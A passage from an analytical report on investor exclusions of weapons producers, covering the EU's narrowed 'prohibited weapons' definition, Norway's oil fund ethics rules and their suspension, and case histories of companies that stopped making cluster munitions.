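|---|---|---|
| Indicator 14 | Investors that report adverse impacts | Disclosure |
| Climate benchmarks | Providers of labelled indices | Exclusion |
| Fund names | Funds with names such as "ESG" or "sustainable" | Exclusion |

In the EU, only national laws, such as those of Italy and the Netherlands, stop ordinary funds from buying shares in cluster munition producers.

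### From "controversial" to "prohibited" weapons

The 2020 climate benchmark regulation used the term "controversial weapons" without listing the weapons it meant. In June 2025 the European Commission announced an amendment as part of a package meant to help bring about up to €800 billion of defence investment over four years, and it adopted the final text on 28 August. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025) replaced the term with "prohibited weapons", which it limited to anti-personnel mines and cluster, biological and chemical weapons.

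A delegated regulation is a detailed rule that the Commission writes under powers from an earlier law. According to the law firm Linklaters, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, usually have three months to veto one but cannot amend it. On 26 November 2025, the Socialists and Democrats, the Greens and The Left tried to get Parliament to veto this regulation. A majority refused, Soler and Genovese reported in the Euronews article *EU opens door to ESG labels for companies producing 'controversial' weapons*.

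The EU published the regulation on 30 December 2025, and it took effect on 19 January 2026. The new definition has applied to labelled indices that already existed since 30 June 2026. Elvinger Hoss' *Sustainable finance update (asset management)* (2026), a note by a Luxembourg law firm, points out that the definition may also affect funds with sustainable names. ESMA's guidelines refer to the same article of the benchmark regulation, so the exclusion for those funds narrowed without any change to the guidelines.

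The table compares the new EU definition with MSCI's ex Controversial Weapons indices.

| Weapon | EU climate benchmarks and fund names | MSCI |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster munitions | Must exclude | Excludes |
| Anti-personnel mines | Must exclude | Excludes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Must exclude | Excludes |
| Anti-vehicle mines | May include | Excludes |
| Depleted uranium | May include | Excludes |
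| White phosphorus | May include | Excludes |
| Blinding lasers and undetectable fragments | May include | Excludes |
| Nuclear weapons | May include | Includes |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | May include | Includes |

A Paris-aligned index can include an aircraft manufacturer that makes a part for nuclear missiles, but would have to exclude it if the part went into cluster rockets.

### Was it only a clarification?

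The Commission made the change mainly for legal certainty. Index providers had to exclude controversial weapons, but the treaties that EU countries have joined refer to prohibited weapons, so providers could not be sure which companies to drop. The new definition also matches the four weapons in indicator 14, which makes the EU's rules more consistent.

This is a good argument for a precise list but not for a short one, since MSCI's longer list is just as clear about which weapons it covers. When the Commission consulted experts from the member states, three countries commented on the scope of the definition, and some suggested widening it. The Commission rejected the suggestions because some of the relevant treaties restrict only the use of a weapon, not its production, and because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the recognised nuclear powers keep their arsenals.

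The nuclear ban treaty covers production, but it does not meet the Commission's other criterion, that most EU member states have joined the treaty. Only three of the 27 have, while 19 belong to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to the Commission's list. The mine ban treaty also easily meets this criterion, even though Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states had announced plans to leave it.

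The Spanish Socialist Jonás Fernández told Parliament that the change would make the term "green" meaningless and mislead investors about what they were buying. He has a point about labels, since a saver who picks a green fund may not expect it to own a maker of nuclear missiles. But excluding weapons was never a climate measure, and a missile maker may well have lower emissions than a cement company in the index.

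Marc Botenga of The Left went further and accused the Commission of intending to boost production of weapons such as incendiaries, blinding lasers and lethal autonomous weapons. The regulation's explanatory memorandum presents the change as part of efforts to remove obstacles to expanding the defence industry, so legal certainty was not the only aim. But it does not single out those weapons, and companies that make them usually make other arms too.

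The practical effect depends on how each provider had interpreted the old term. A provider that had read it to include nuclear weapons may now admit companies that make them, but nothing needs to change if it had never counted them. The definition is a minimum, so providers and fund managers may exclude more. National bans still apply.

### The Commission's advice on defence

The Commission released its notice on defence investment with the June 2025 package, and the EU officially published it on the same day as the regulation. The notice gives guidance on how to apply existing rules. The Commission stresses that these rules do not limit the financing of any sector, and that investors may conclude that a European defence company contributes to a social objective by protecting peace and security, though they must assess this case by case and may not presume it.

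The Commission also discourages funds from excluding companies that earn more than a set share of their revenue from defence. Campaigners object that such thresholds miss large producers, while the Commission objects that they exclude small defence companies, which have no civilian revenue to lower the defence share. It wants investors, supervisors and the organisations that award sustainability labels to judge companies individually and to base weapons exclusions on the four listed types.

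That advice could eventually matter more than the new definition, because many funds exclude far more than the law requires. The advice cannot force funds to drop these extra exclusions, but a label provider that follows it would no longer automatically reject a fund for investing in a nuclear weapons producer.

### The new disclosure regulation

The EU is also replacing much of the SFDR. The Commission proposed a revision on 20 November 2025, and the Council agreed its negotiating position on 24 June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 19 November 2026. Renew Europe, the lead negotiator's political group, explains in *Green finance reform* (2026) that the EU is revising the SFDR because the market used it as a label, although lawmakers had designed it as a transparency rule.

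The revision creates three official product categories: sustainable, transition and ESG basics. At least 70 percent of a product's investments must follow its stated strategy, and products in all three categories must exclude harmful sectors and activities, according to *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. The Council of the EU (2026) had called in its negotiating position for exclusions that maintain continuity with the climate benchmark rules and ESMA's guidelines, so the exclusions are likely to cover the four prohibited weapons.

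If so, the law would become stricter for some funds. At present, a fund that promotes its environmental record can own a cluster munition producer if it makes the required disclosures and avoids words such as "green" in its name. It would have to sell that holding to enter one of the new categories.

But less information would be public. The deal ends the requirement for banks and asset managers to report adverse impact indicators, including the one on weapons, for their business as a whole. Rules for individual products may not fill the gap. The Council wanted sustainable and transition products to report three indicators but let institutions choose which, so a fund could leave out weapons. Campaigners would then have one fewer official figure to check against an institution's promises. In a 2026 statement, *SFDR review*, the sustainable finance association Eurosif criticised letting institutions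 choose the indicators because it makes funds harder to compare.

The new rules will apply two years after the EU publishes them, according to Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026). If the EU publishes them in early 2027, the present disclosure rules will last until early 2029.

### Did sustainable funds buy more weapons shares?

Sustainable funds were moving into nuclear weapons companies well before the new definition took effect in January 2026. Soler and Genovese cite a Bloomberg analysis which found that the number of ESG share funds exposed to the nuclear arms industry had risen by more than 50 percent since February 2022. The new definition cannot explain that rise, and the war in Ukraine and the looser policies of individual investors are more likely causes.

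The analysis counts funds rather than dollars, so higher share prices do not inflate its figures as they do PAX and ICAN's totals. It could still overstate the change in behaviour, because a fund with a tiny holding counts as much as one with a large holding, and the number of ESG funds may have grown.

There is little evidence from after the change. Goodwin, citing the trade press in July 2026, reports that actively managed Article 9 funds had added little defence exposure, and that the exposure was concentrated in French funds and index funds. These findings cover defence in general, not nuclear weapons specifically, but they suggest that permission alone did not persuade many managers to buy.

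The index funds could change faster, because their managers don't choose what the funds hold. In April 2026 MSCI asked investors about changing how its climate action indices treat nuclear weapons, according to Responsible Investor's *MSCI mulls changes to climate benchmarks methodology*. A good test of the EU's new definition would compare the nuclear weapons holdings of funds that track labelled climate indices, before and after 30 June 2026, with those of similar funds outside the rules. The first full quarter after that date ended only in September.

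## Norway's oil fund: the record of one large investor

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, known as the oil fund, closely follows a broad world index. For two decades it has dropped companies from that index on ethical grounds and published its reasons, which makes its record unusually easy to study. At the end of 2025 it owned shares in about 7,200 companies and was worth 21.3 trillion kroner, or about €1.8 trillion. Transfers from the fund pay for roughly 27 percent of the government's budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), so even small losses matter politically.

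### Who decided what

From 2015 until November 2025, politicians set the fund's ethical rules but did not decide whether to exclude individual companies. The finance ministry, which had made those decisions itself until 2015, wrote the ethical guidelines, and parliament endorsed them. The Council on Ethics, which the government set up in November 2004, investigated companies and recommended whether to exclude them or place them under observation. The executive board of Norges Bank, the central bank, which manages the fund, then decided. The council published its recommendation, and the bank published its decision.

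The council hires two monitoring services to search for companies that may fall under the guidelines, and also takes tips from campaigners and the public. It asks a company for information early on, and if it intends to recommend action over the company's conduct, it sends the company a draft for comment. Most cases end well before that stage. In 2025 the council, with a staff of nine, assessed 363 companies and made recommendations on only 19, according to the Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025*.

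One of the guidelines' two kinds of criteria is product-based and covers certain weapons, tobacco, recreational cannabis and coal. Once the council establishes that a company makes cluster munitions, exclusion follows almost automatically. Coal is different because Norges Bank can exclude coal companies without the council's recommendation.

Conduct-based criteria cover what a company does, such as abusing workers, paying bribes or contributing to violations in a war. The council has to judge how serious the violation is, whether it is likely to continue and how closely the company is involved. Norges Bank also has more choice, since it may exclude the company, observe it for some years or try to change its behaviour as a shareholder.

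### Weapons in the fund's record

The fund began excluding makers of cluster munitions in 2005, before Belgium passed its law and almost three years before states agreed on the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics and Raytheon were among the first companies excluded. The fund began excluding nuclear weapons producers in January 2006. It therefore applied Norway's own humanitarian standard, and still does for nuclear weapons, because Norway has not joined the nuclear ban treaty.

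The Council on Ethics has published totals for 2015 to 2025:

| What Norges Bank decided after the council's advice | Companies |
|---|---|
| Exclude | 88 |
| Place under observation | 23 |
| Follow up through engagement | 10 |
| Revoke an exclusion | 20 |
| End an observation | 12 |

The bank did not always follow the council's advice. It placed seven companies under observation that the council had wanted to exclude. Thirteen of the 88 exclusions resulted from changes to the guidelines during the period.

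Weapons production clearly accounts for a minority of the 88, although the council's review does not divide them by criterion. At least four of the exclusions were for nuclear weapons work: BAE Systems, L3Harris, General Dynamics and Larsen & Toubro. Almost a quarter of all decisions to exclude or observe concerned companies linked to the conflicts in Myanmar, the West Bank, Sudan and Ukraine, and nearly as many concerned labour abuses.

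The full list shows the proportions better, because many weapons makers have been on it since before 2015. At the end of 2025, it had 115 companies excluded on the council's advice. In September 2026, it had 14 nuclear weapons producers and two cluster munition producers, equal to about one in seven of the 2025 total.

The 20 revoked exclusions show that a company can get off the list, but they are weak evidence that exclusion changes companies, because the council recommends readmission once the reason for exclusion no longer applies, whether the company reformed under pressure, sold a factory or lost a contract. Some of the 20 were excluded before 2015, so they are not all among the 88.

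Changing companies was never the fund's stated purpose anyway. It excludes companies to avoid owning a share of serious wrongdoing, and by that standard its weapons rule has mostly worked. The main dispute is over the definition of a nuclear weapons producer. In June 2026 a minority of parliament's finance committee counted seven companies linked to nuclear weapons production that the fund still owned, according to ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*

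Other investors copy the fund's exclusion list. Equinor Asset Management (2025), which belongs to the Norwegian oil company Equinor, publishes its own list with a column for reasons. For Aerojet Rocketdyne and many others, the reason given is "NBIM exclusion list". NBIM is Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the bank that runs the fund. Aerojet was still on Equinor's list in May 2025, a year after the fund excluded Aerojet's new owner, L3Harris.

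Copying saves a smaller investor the cost of its own investigations, and one Norwegian decision can then lead several funds to sell. It is harder to tell how often this happens outside Norway. A group of civil society organisations argues in its *Submission to Commission reviewing the Norwegian Government Pension Fund’s Ethical Framework* that the fund influences investors and policymakers far beyond the country. That is plausible, but these groups were trying to protect the fund's ethical rules, and a Norwegian company's list doesn't show what foreign investors do.

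### What the exclusions cost

Norges Bank estimates the cost of excluding companies by comparing the return on the fund's share index without them to the return on the same index with them included. The remaining companies take over an excluded company's weight in the index, so the fund loses return if the excluded company then does better than the others, and gains if it does worse.

In February 2026 the bank reported that product-based exclusions had reduced the index's cumulative return by around 3.51 percentage points, or 0.04 points a year. According to IPE, which quotes the report, the bank attributed the reduction mainly to excluding weapons manufacturers. Defence shares worldwide returned 320 percent over the ten years to early 2026, compared with 198 percent for shares in general, and most of the defence gains came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

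The two figures look inconsistent, since 0.04 points a year would take almost 90 years to add up to 3.51. But the cumulative figure includes compounding. The bank's earlier estimates started in 2006, and the new figures fit a period of 20 years from the same date. For example:

- At 8 percent a year, 100 kroner grows to about 466 kroner in 20 years.
- At 8.04 percent a year, it grows to about 469.50 kroner.
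- The difference is about 3.5 percent of the original 100 kroner, but only 0.7 percent of the final amount.

The annual figure is therefore a better guide to the cost, and it has fallen. An estimate covering 12 years put the loss from product-based exclusions at 2.4 points, or 0.10 points a year, according to CIO's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund's Returns*. If both estimates start in 2006 and use the same method, the product-based exclusions as a group must have helped returns slightly between 2018 and 2025, even though defence shares did so well. Tobacco may be part of the explanation. IPE reported that it made up almost half the value of the excluded companies in 2015, and excluding it helps whenever tobacco shares lag the market.

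In the 12-year estimate, the conduct-based exclusions had the opposite effect, adding about 0.9 points to the cumulative return, so all the ethical exclusions together reduced it by 1.6 points. There is no reason to expect either effect to last, because both depend on which industries happen to do well.

At the fund's present size, 0.04 percent of its shares is about 6 billion kroner a year, assuming that shares make up 70 percent of the fund, as its strategy prescribes. By comparison, running the whole fund costs about 8 billion kroner a year, and the council's budget for 2025 was 20.3 million kroner.

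### From Gaza to the suspension

The rules survived two decades of weapons exclusions. They ran into trouble over companies whose ordinary products were used in a war.

In August 2025, during an election campaign, the newspaper Aftenposten revealed that the fund had invested in a company that maintains bombers used in Gaza. The Socialist Left Party, whose support the minority Labour government relied on, refused to negotiate a budget until the fund had divested from several companies. On 25 August the fund announced that it was excluding five Israeli banking companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had been used to demolish homes in Gaza. Wergeland and Lydersen (2026), in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk*, describe a sharp reaction from the US government, whose State Department said it was very concerned about the exclusion.

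Caterpillar was a conduct case, meaning that the fund objected to how a customer used the company's bulldozers, not to the bulldozers themselves. This raised the question of which other companies contribute to violations by selling ordinary products to a government at war. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, which are among the largest companies in the world, all sell cloud computing to Israeli public bodies.

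Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg argued that a fund barred from owning these three would no longer be an index fund. The concern was real, because the fund's results would depend heavily on one ethical decision. If, for example, the three made up 8 percent of the index and rose by 30 percent in a year when everything else rose by 10 percent, the index would return 11.6 percent and a fund without them 10 percent. That gap of 1.6 points is 40 times the annual cost of the product-based exclusions, and would come to about 240 billion kroner on the oil fund's shares. If the three did badly, the fund would gain from excluding them.

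It is less clear that the old rules would have forced the fund to sell. Norges Bank made the final decision on conduct-based recommendations, and it could have kept the shares and pressed the companies to change instead. The council also considered how important a company's contribution was and whether it had adapted its products for use in the conflict, so a company providing a standard cloud service might have avoided a recommendation to exclude it. But if the council had publicly recommended exclusion, the bank would have had to choose between selling a very large holding and refusing publicly, which would have been awkward.

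The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, wrote that the public debate had overlooked many nuances in what counts as a contribution. The committee behind the original guidelines had required that the harm be reasonably foreseeable and systematically or causally linked to the company's operations. In 2020, another committee recommended a slightly broader reading that also covered supply chains.

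Stoltenberg told parliament on 23 October 2025 that the rules needed a review. On 4 November parliament agreed and suspended much of the council's work. According to ICAN Norge, Labour had proposed the measure that same day, without the usual committee stage. The Conservatives, the Progress Party, the Christian Democrats and the Centre Party voted for it, while Labour's usual partners on the left objected strongly.

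Three days later the government issued temporary guidelines under which the council sends Norges Bank confidential risk assessments and neither body can start a new exclusion. The bank keeps its ordinary powers as a shareholder, including the power to sell (Norwegian Ministry of Finance, *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework*, 2025). Recommendations that the bank had not yet decided on also became confidential. The council and the bank have published outcomes for only eight of the 19 companies on which the council had made recommendations in 2025.

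The suspension also covered product-based criteria, although these had not caused the dispute. A new maker of cluster munitions could not be added to the public list today, so investors that copy the list would not learn about the company from it. Existing exclusions remain in force, and the council can still publish a recommendation to revoke one.

One council member, the lawyer Cecilie Hellestveit, resigned. A UN working group on business and human rights also criticised the change, according to a 2026 report for LO, Norway's trade union confederation. In March 2026 the working group said that removing the option to divest over breaches of international norms was incompatible with the UN's guiding principles for business.

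### The proposed exception for allies' nuclear weapons

The government gave the review to a nine-member committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former governor of Norges Bank. Its mandate specifically included nuclear weapons. The committee delivered its report, NOU 2026: 11, on 15 October 2026.

The committee proposes that the Council on Ethics remain independent and continue to assess companies, but stop recommending measures. Norges Bank would choose the measure and would normally try engagement first, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The bank could still exclude companies, and their names and the reasons for excluding them would again be public. This would restore much of what the suspension removed. But if the bank kept its shares in a company, the public might no longer learn that the council had serious concerns about it.

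The committee would keep the ban on producers of nuclear weapons, except those based in a country that is Norway's ally and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. Only the United States, the United Kingdom and France meet both conditions.

The fund could therefore invest again in most of the 14 excluded nuclear weapons companies, including BAE Systems, General Dynamics and Honeywell. Larsen & Toubro would stay excluded because India is outside the treaty and is not an ally. Airbus's case is less certain because it runs its business from France but is legally a Dutch company, and the Netherlands has no nuclear weapons of its own. Its eligibility could depend on how the final rule defines where a company is based. The exception would not apply to producers of cluster munitions.

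The committee's main argument is that Norway depends on these weapons. According to the press release quoted in FriFagbevegelse's *Ny rapport om Oljefondet* (2026), NATO's nuclear umbrella has become more important and the companies make weapons Norway needs for its own protection. Stoltenberg, a former head of NATO, called it a paradox that the fund cannot invest in companies that make the alliance's deterrent credible. Hans Andreas Limi of the Progress Party added that Norway already buys defence equipment from some of the same companies, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026).

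The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the exclusion weakens Norway's security. The fund mostly buys existing shares from other investors, which gives the manufacturers no money. They kept building missiles and submarines throughout the years the fund excluded them, and there is little reason to think that buying their shares again would strengthen the deterrent. For the same reason, opponents of lifting the exclusion would struggle to show that keeping it leads to fewer nuclear weapons.

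The disagreement is mostly about whether Norway should profit from the weapons. The old guidelines were based on a weapon's effects in normal use, and a warhead's effects are the same whichever country owns it. ICAN Norge argues that a single nuclear explosion over a city would still cause injuries that no health service could handle. The Norwegian Red Cross called the proposal a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Supporters can answer that deterrence is meant to prevent such an explosion, so the weapons should be judged by whether they make war less likely.

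Gjedrem went further when presenting the report, saying the committee considered the production of nuclear weapons ethical if it stayed within the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*. The proposed rule is narrower than that principle because it depends on Norway's alliances. It would admit American producers but exclude Russian and Chinese ones, although Russia and China are also nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

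This is a problem for a government that wants the world to see the fund as a purely financial investor. In its March 2026 white paper, the government warned that other countries might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy. The old nuclear rule treated American and Chinese missile makers alike, but under the new rule a change in Norway's alliances would change what the fund may own.

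The financial case for the exception is modest. Weapons are the main reason product-based exclusions have cost anything, but the total cost is only 0.04 points a year, and readmitting some producers would recover only part of it. Past losses also don't show whether defence shares will beat the market in future.

The proposal has split Labour as well as parliament. The leader of Labour's youth organisation and Raymond Johansen, a former party secretary, criticised it. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the government needs for its budget, oppose investing in nuclear weapons, and the Liberals called the idea "enormously problematic". The Progress Party welcomed it, and the Conservatives called the report a good starting point. Labour could perhaps pass the change with parties to its right, as it did with the suspension, though this might weaken its position in the next budget negotiations.

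Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre said in October that the report would go out for consultation before the government took a position. IPE expects a final decision in 2027. The temporary guidelines apply until parliament decides, so the nuclear weapons companies remain excluded for now.

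## Case histories of companies that stopped production

Several makers of cluster munitions stopped production, and campaigners give investors part of the credit. This claim is strongest when a company gave up a weapon that still had buyers, because a company without orders would probably have stopped anyway. The nuclear weapons makers that Norway's oil fund excluded from its investments kept building missiles and submarines.

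### Textron

Textron, an American maker of aircraft, vehicles and weapons, produced an air-dropped cluster bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, or CBU-105 in its later version. By 2014 it had supplied more than 7,900 of them, mostly to the US Air Force, according to Stop Explosive Investments. But *United States*, a country profile by the Cluster Munition Coalition's research project, The Monitor, reports that the country last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007 and afterwards made them only for foreign buyers. India placed a $257 million order in 2011, and South Korea bought 367 of the bombs for $325 million in 2012.

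US policy on unexploded submunitions at first helped Textron. According to *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016), from 2008 the United States exported only cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1 percent, and claimed that only Textron's CBU-105 met that standard. In 2015 Saudi Arabia used the bomb in Yemen, the first documented use by a foreign buyer. Human Rights Watch found submunitions there that had failed to separate or explode, which cast doubt on the 1 percent claim. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia. A month later the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against making the suspension harder to reverse.

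Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* counted 49 financial institutions with about $12.4 billion invested in Textron in 2016, many of which campaigners had lobbied. Activists also protested at the company's headquarters in Providence, Rhode Island, where police arrested three activists in April 2016 who had chained themselves to the front doors, according to Human Rights Watch (2016).

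On 30 August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb. Its *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing with the US securities regulator, gave "reduced orders" as the reason. It added that foreign sales needed approval from the administration and Congress, which the political environment had made difficult to obtain. The filing mentioned neither investors nor harm to civilians. Business Standard reported that a spokesman still called the bomb "smart" and "reliable".

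Beenes and Uiterwaal nevertheless attribute the decision "at least partly" to pressure from the financial sector. That is possible, since a company has little reason to admit that campaigners influenced it. But Textron's explanation fits the events well. The US government had stopped buying the bombs, and exporting them had just become a political liability. Campaigners probably contributed, mainly by documenting what the bombs did in Yemen, which put pressure on the government that approved the sales.

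The bomb was also a small part of Textron's business. *Textron* (gregina, 2018), a company profile from a Mexican university, gives the company's 2016 sales as $13.8 billion, about 35 percent of them from arms. Even if Textron had delivered the whole Indian order in a single year, the order would have made up less than 2 percent of total sales. Textron could therefore give up the bomb with little loss of revenue under any kind of pressure, so investors' influence cannot be separated from the other causes in this case.

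Textron made its last delivery in the second quarter of 2017. It continued to help the Indian Air Force test the bomb under a contract that ran until at least November 2018, and it had a similar support contract with the US government. Existing stocks also remained after American production ended. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition. Some of the shells Ukrainian gunners fired had markings from the 1980s and 1990s.

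### Orbital ATK and Northrop Grumman

Orbital ATK made a rocket motor solely for the CBU-105, so it had no other use for the production line once Textron stopped ordering. It delivered the last motors in 2016. The following year it wrote to PAX that production had ended, and also notified several investors and banks. It said publicly that cluster munitions had no place in a modern army's arsenal.

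Beenes and Uiterwaal partly credit pressure from the financial sector in this case too. But Orbital ATK had already lost the customer for its motor and would have had to stop production even if no investor had complained. Investor pressure better explains why the company then announced publicly that it had stopped.

Northrop Grumman, a much larger arms company, bought Orbital ATK in June 2018 and inherited a contract to test ageing parts of an older cluster bomb for the US Air Force. The company stressed that the parts it tested were permanently removed from the stockpile. Beenes and Uiterwaal replied that the test reports helped the Air Force maintain the remaining bombs, and they asked investors to press Northrop Grumman to stop. In January 2021 the company announced it was ending its participation, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*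 (2021).

This decision is better evidence of outside pressure than the end of rocket motor production, because the Air Force still had the bombs and presumably still needed someone to test them. Human Rights Watch credits the growing stigma against the weapon, which could have influenced the company through investors, the press or its own staff. The decision did not reduce the stockpile.

### Singapore Technologies Engineering

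Singapore's only manufacturer of cluster munitions, Singapore Technologies Engineering, announced in November 2015 that it would no longer make them. Its chief executive, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that the company made the decision partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about its position.

This company linked its decision to investors more directly than any other in these cases, and its chief executive gave that reason when the company announced the decision, not years later. The main rival explanations for Textron's decision don't obviously apply here, since this company did not need Washington's approval to sell its own weapons and was not at the centre of the outrage over Yemen.

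If the Singaporean company had no orders left, investors' questions may only have persuaded it to promise publicly to stop production that had already ended. Companies can announce an exit long after deciding on it. The Romanian company Aeroteh told the coalition's researchers in July 2023 that it had decided in 2008 to stay out of cluster munitions. Singapore's government has made no promise of its own, so the coalition still lists the country as a producer.

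### Hanwha

Hanwha, a South Korean conglomerate, made cluster rockets, bombs and artillery shells, and said in 2007 that the South Korean government was its only customer. It exported rockets to Pakistan the next year. In 2011 it produced 42,800 cluster shells and 6,150 large rockets, according to The Monitor's *Korea, Republic of*, which cites the South Korean government. Beenes and Uiterwaal take the 42,800 to be individual submunitions, which would make the output far smaller, because one shell holds dozens.

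Norway's oil fund, a very large investor, publicly excluded Hanwha in January 2008, and the company produced all of these after that. Hanwha did not answer PAX's requests for information, and as late as February 2017 it applied for a patent on a self-destruct fuze for submunitions.

Hanwha eventually transferred its cluster munition business to another firm. A business with no prospect of orders is hard to pass on, so this one seems to have still had value. Investor pressure therefore explains the transfer better than a collapse in demand does, though an ordinary corporate reorganisation could also explain it.

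South Korea's defence ministry reported that no company in the country made cluster munitions in 2020. In June 2025 it confirmed that a contractor had made some in 2024, but would not disclose the type. It did not name the contractor, which could be the firm that took over Hanwha's cluster munitions business or another South Korean producer. A transfer of this kind lets investors own Hanwha with fewer ethical concerns, while the army can still buy cluster munitions.

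### Israel: production stops and starts again

Israel Military Industries (IMI) was one of the world's main producers of cluster munitions. By 2004 it had made more than 60 million M85 submunitions, according to The Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. It later developed the M999, an artillery shell that releases nine larger submunitions. The Israeli state owned IMI until November 2018, when Elbit Systems, a listed company, bought it.

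Before Elbit bought IMI, PAX asked Elbit to promise to end IMI's production of cluster munitions. Elbit declined to comment. In January 2019, during a public dispute with the bank HSBC over these weapons, an Elbit vice president said that IMI would not continue producing them. In October 2020, Elbit confirmed to PAX that it had stopped producing, selling and delivering the M999 and every other munition banned by the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

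Elbit cancelled the M999 after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). Lost orders are a poor explanation, because the M999 was a new product and the US Army had spent $2.5 million on testing it in 2018. IMI had made cluster munitions for as long as the state owned it, and stopped soon after Elbit, which had foreign shareholders, bought it. Of all these cases, Elbit's best separates investor pressure from falling demand.

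It also shows how a government can get around that pressure. In 2018 Israel set up a new state-owned arms company, Tomer, with no restriction on making cluster weapons. The US Army adopted the M999 under a new name, the XM1208, and on 30 September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract with Tomer to produce it. The Intercept reports that the deal is worth $210 million over three years. Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* puts the most the Pentagon could order under the contract at $829.1 million. No other company was allowed to compete, and the press did not report the deal until February 2026.

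The contract adds about $70 million a year to Tomer's sales, or 40 percent of the previous year's $173 million. Tomer pays half its profit to the Israeli government. It has no investors comparable to those lobbied in the campaign that worked on Elbit.

The new shell is still a cluster munition under the convention. It carries nine submunitions, which is below the convention's limit of ten, but the exemption also requires each one to detect and engage a single target. These submunitions instead burst in the air and scatter about 1,200 tungsten fragments each.

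Elbit may not have fully stopped production. The Intercept found a 2024 US Army publication that lists Elbit as a production partner for the XM1208, and Elbit did not immediately respond to The Intercept's questions. In 2025, the Cluster Munition Coalition considered it unclear whether the original manufacturer was involved. If Elbit does supply parts, it has broken its 2020 promise.

On 5 December 2025 the US Army began looking for American companies that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. If a listed company takes the work, its shareholders will have to decide whether they still object to production, this time when the company has a large customer.

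### Who makes cluster munitions now

According to Mines Action Canada, the 2026 edition of *Cluster Munition Monitor* found evidence of new production in nine countries: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Humanity & Inclusion's list leaves out Myanmar and Poland, probably because it counts only evidence from 2026. The previous edition found new production in four countries (Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea) and described Israel, Poland and Romania as reporting no active production. Some of the increase may reflect better evidence, but Israel's new contract is a real change.

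The known producers are state-owned in at least four of the nine countries:

- **Israel:** Tomer belongs to the government.
- **Myanmar:** the producer is the state's Directorate of Defence Industries, according to DVB (2026), a Burmese news organisation.
- **North Korea:** the state runs the arms industry. It tested five missiles with a new cluster warhead on 19 April 2026, as Davenport (2026), in *North Korea Tests Missiles with Cluster Munitions*, describes.
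- **China:** the two producers that Beenes and Uiterwaal identified, Norinco and China Aerospace Science and Industry, are both state-owned.

Russia is probably a fifth, since state-controlled groups dominate its arms industry. Handicap International's published summary of the findings names no companies in Poland or Romania.

State-owned companies can still raise outside money. The two Chinese producers have no listed shares, but Beenes and Uiterwaal found that Chinese banks and securities firms had provided them with billions of dollars. Only the producers in Israel, Myanmar and North Korea seem to depend entirely on governments and customers for money.

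Foreign investors have a clear way to buy shares in arms makers only in India and South Korea. Bharat Dynamics, an Indian missile maker that the state used to own outright, was listed on the Indian stock exchanges in March 2018, and South Korea's Poongsan and LIG Nex1 also have outside shareholders. It is uncertain whether these companies made the weapons described in the latest *Monitor*. Even if they did, a campaign aimed at shareholders could reach producers in perhaps two of the nine countries.

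### Has any company left nuclear weapons work?

There is no well-documented case of a company giving up nuclear weapons work because of its investors. The examples PAX uses to argue that divestment changes companies all concern cluster munitions.

The changes at Honeywell, Jacobs and Aerojet Rocketdyne are not good evidence of investor pressure either. Honeywell ended one kind of nuclear work but kept another, and the other two companies' work seems to have passed to new owners.

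Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2017, but PAX and ICAN still list it for work on American nuclear missiles. Its two contracts for Minuteman missile parts are together worth less than half a percent of its 2025 revenue. That Textron has kept this work suggests that a small share of revenue and some unhappy investors are not enough to make a company leave.

The US government had stopped buying Textron's cluster bomb and was making it harder to sell abroad, whereas it still buys parts for the Minuteman and is paying for a successor. Many more investors also exclude cluster munitions than nuclear weapons. The comparison therefore cannot prove that orders mattered more than investors, but it suggests that investors would find it much harder to push a company out of a business its government wants to expand.

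## Theory: how exclusion could raise a company's cost of capital

When a pension fund sells its shares in a weapons maker, another investor buys them and the company loses no money. Some economists think divestment can still affect the company through its share price. The buyer could already have bought more shares at the old price and chose not to, so the seller has to accept a lower one.

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) presented the first formal model of this effect, using polluting companies. If some investors refuse to own a company, fewer people share its risk. Each remaining investor has to hold more of its stock than they would like, and will do so only if the price is lower.

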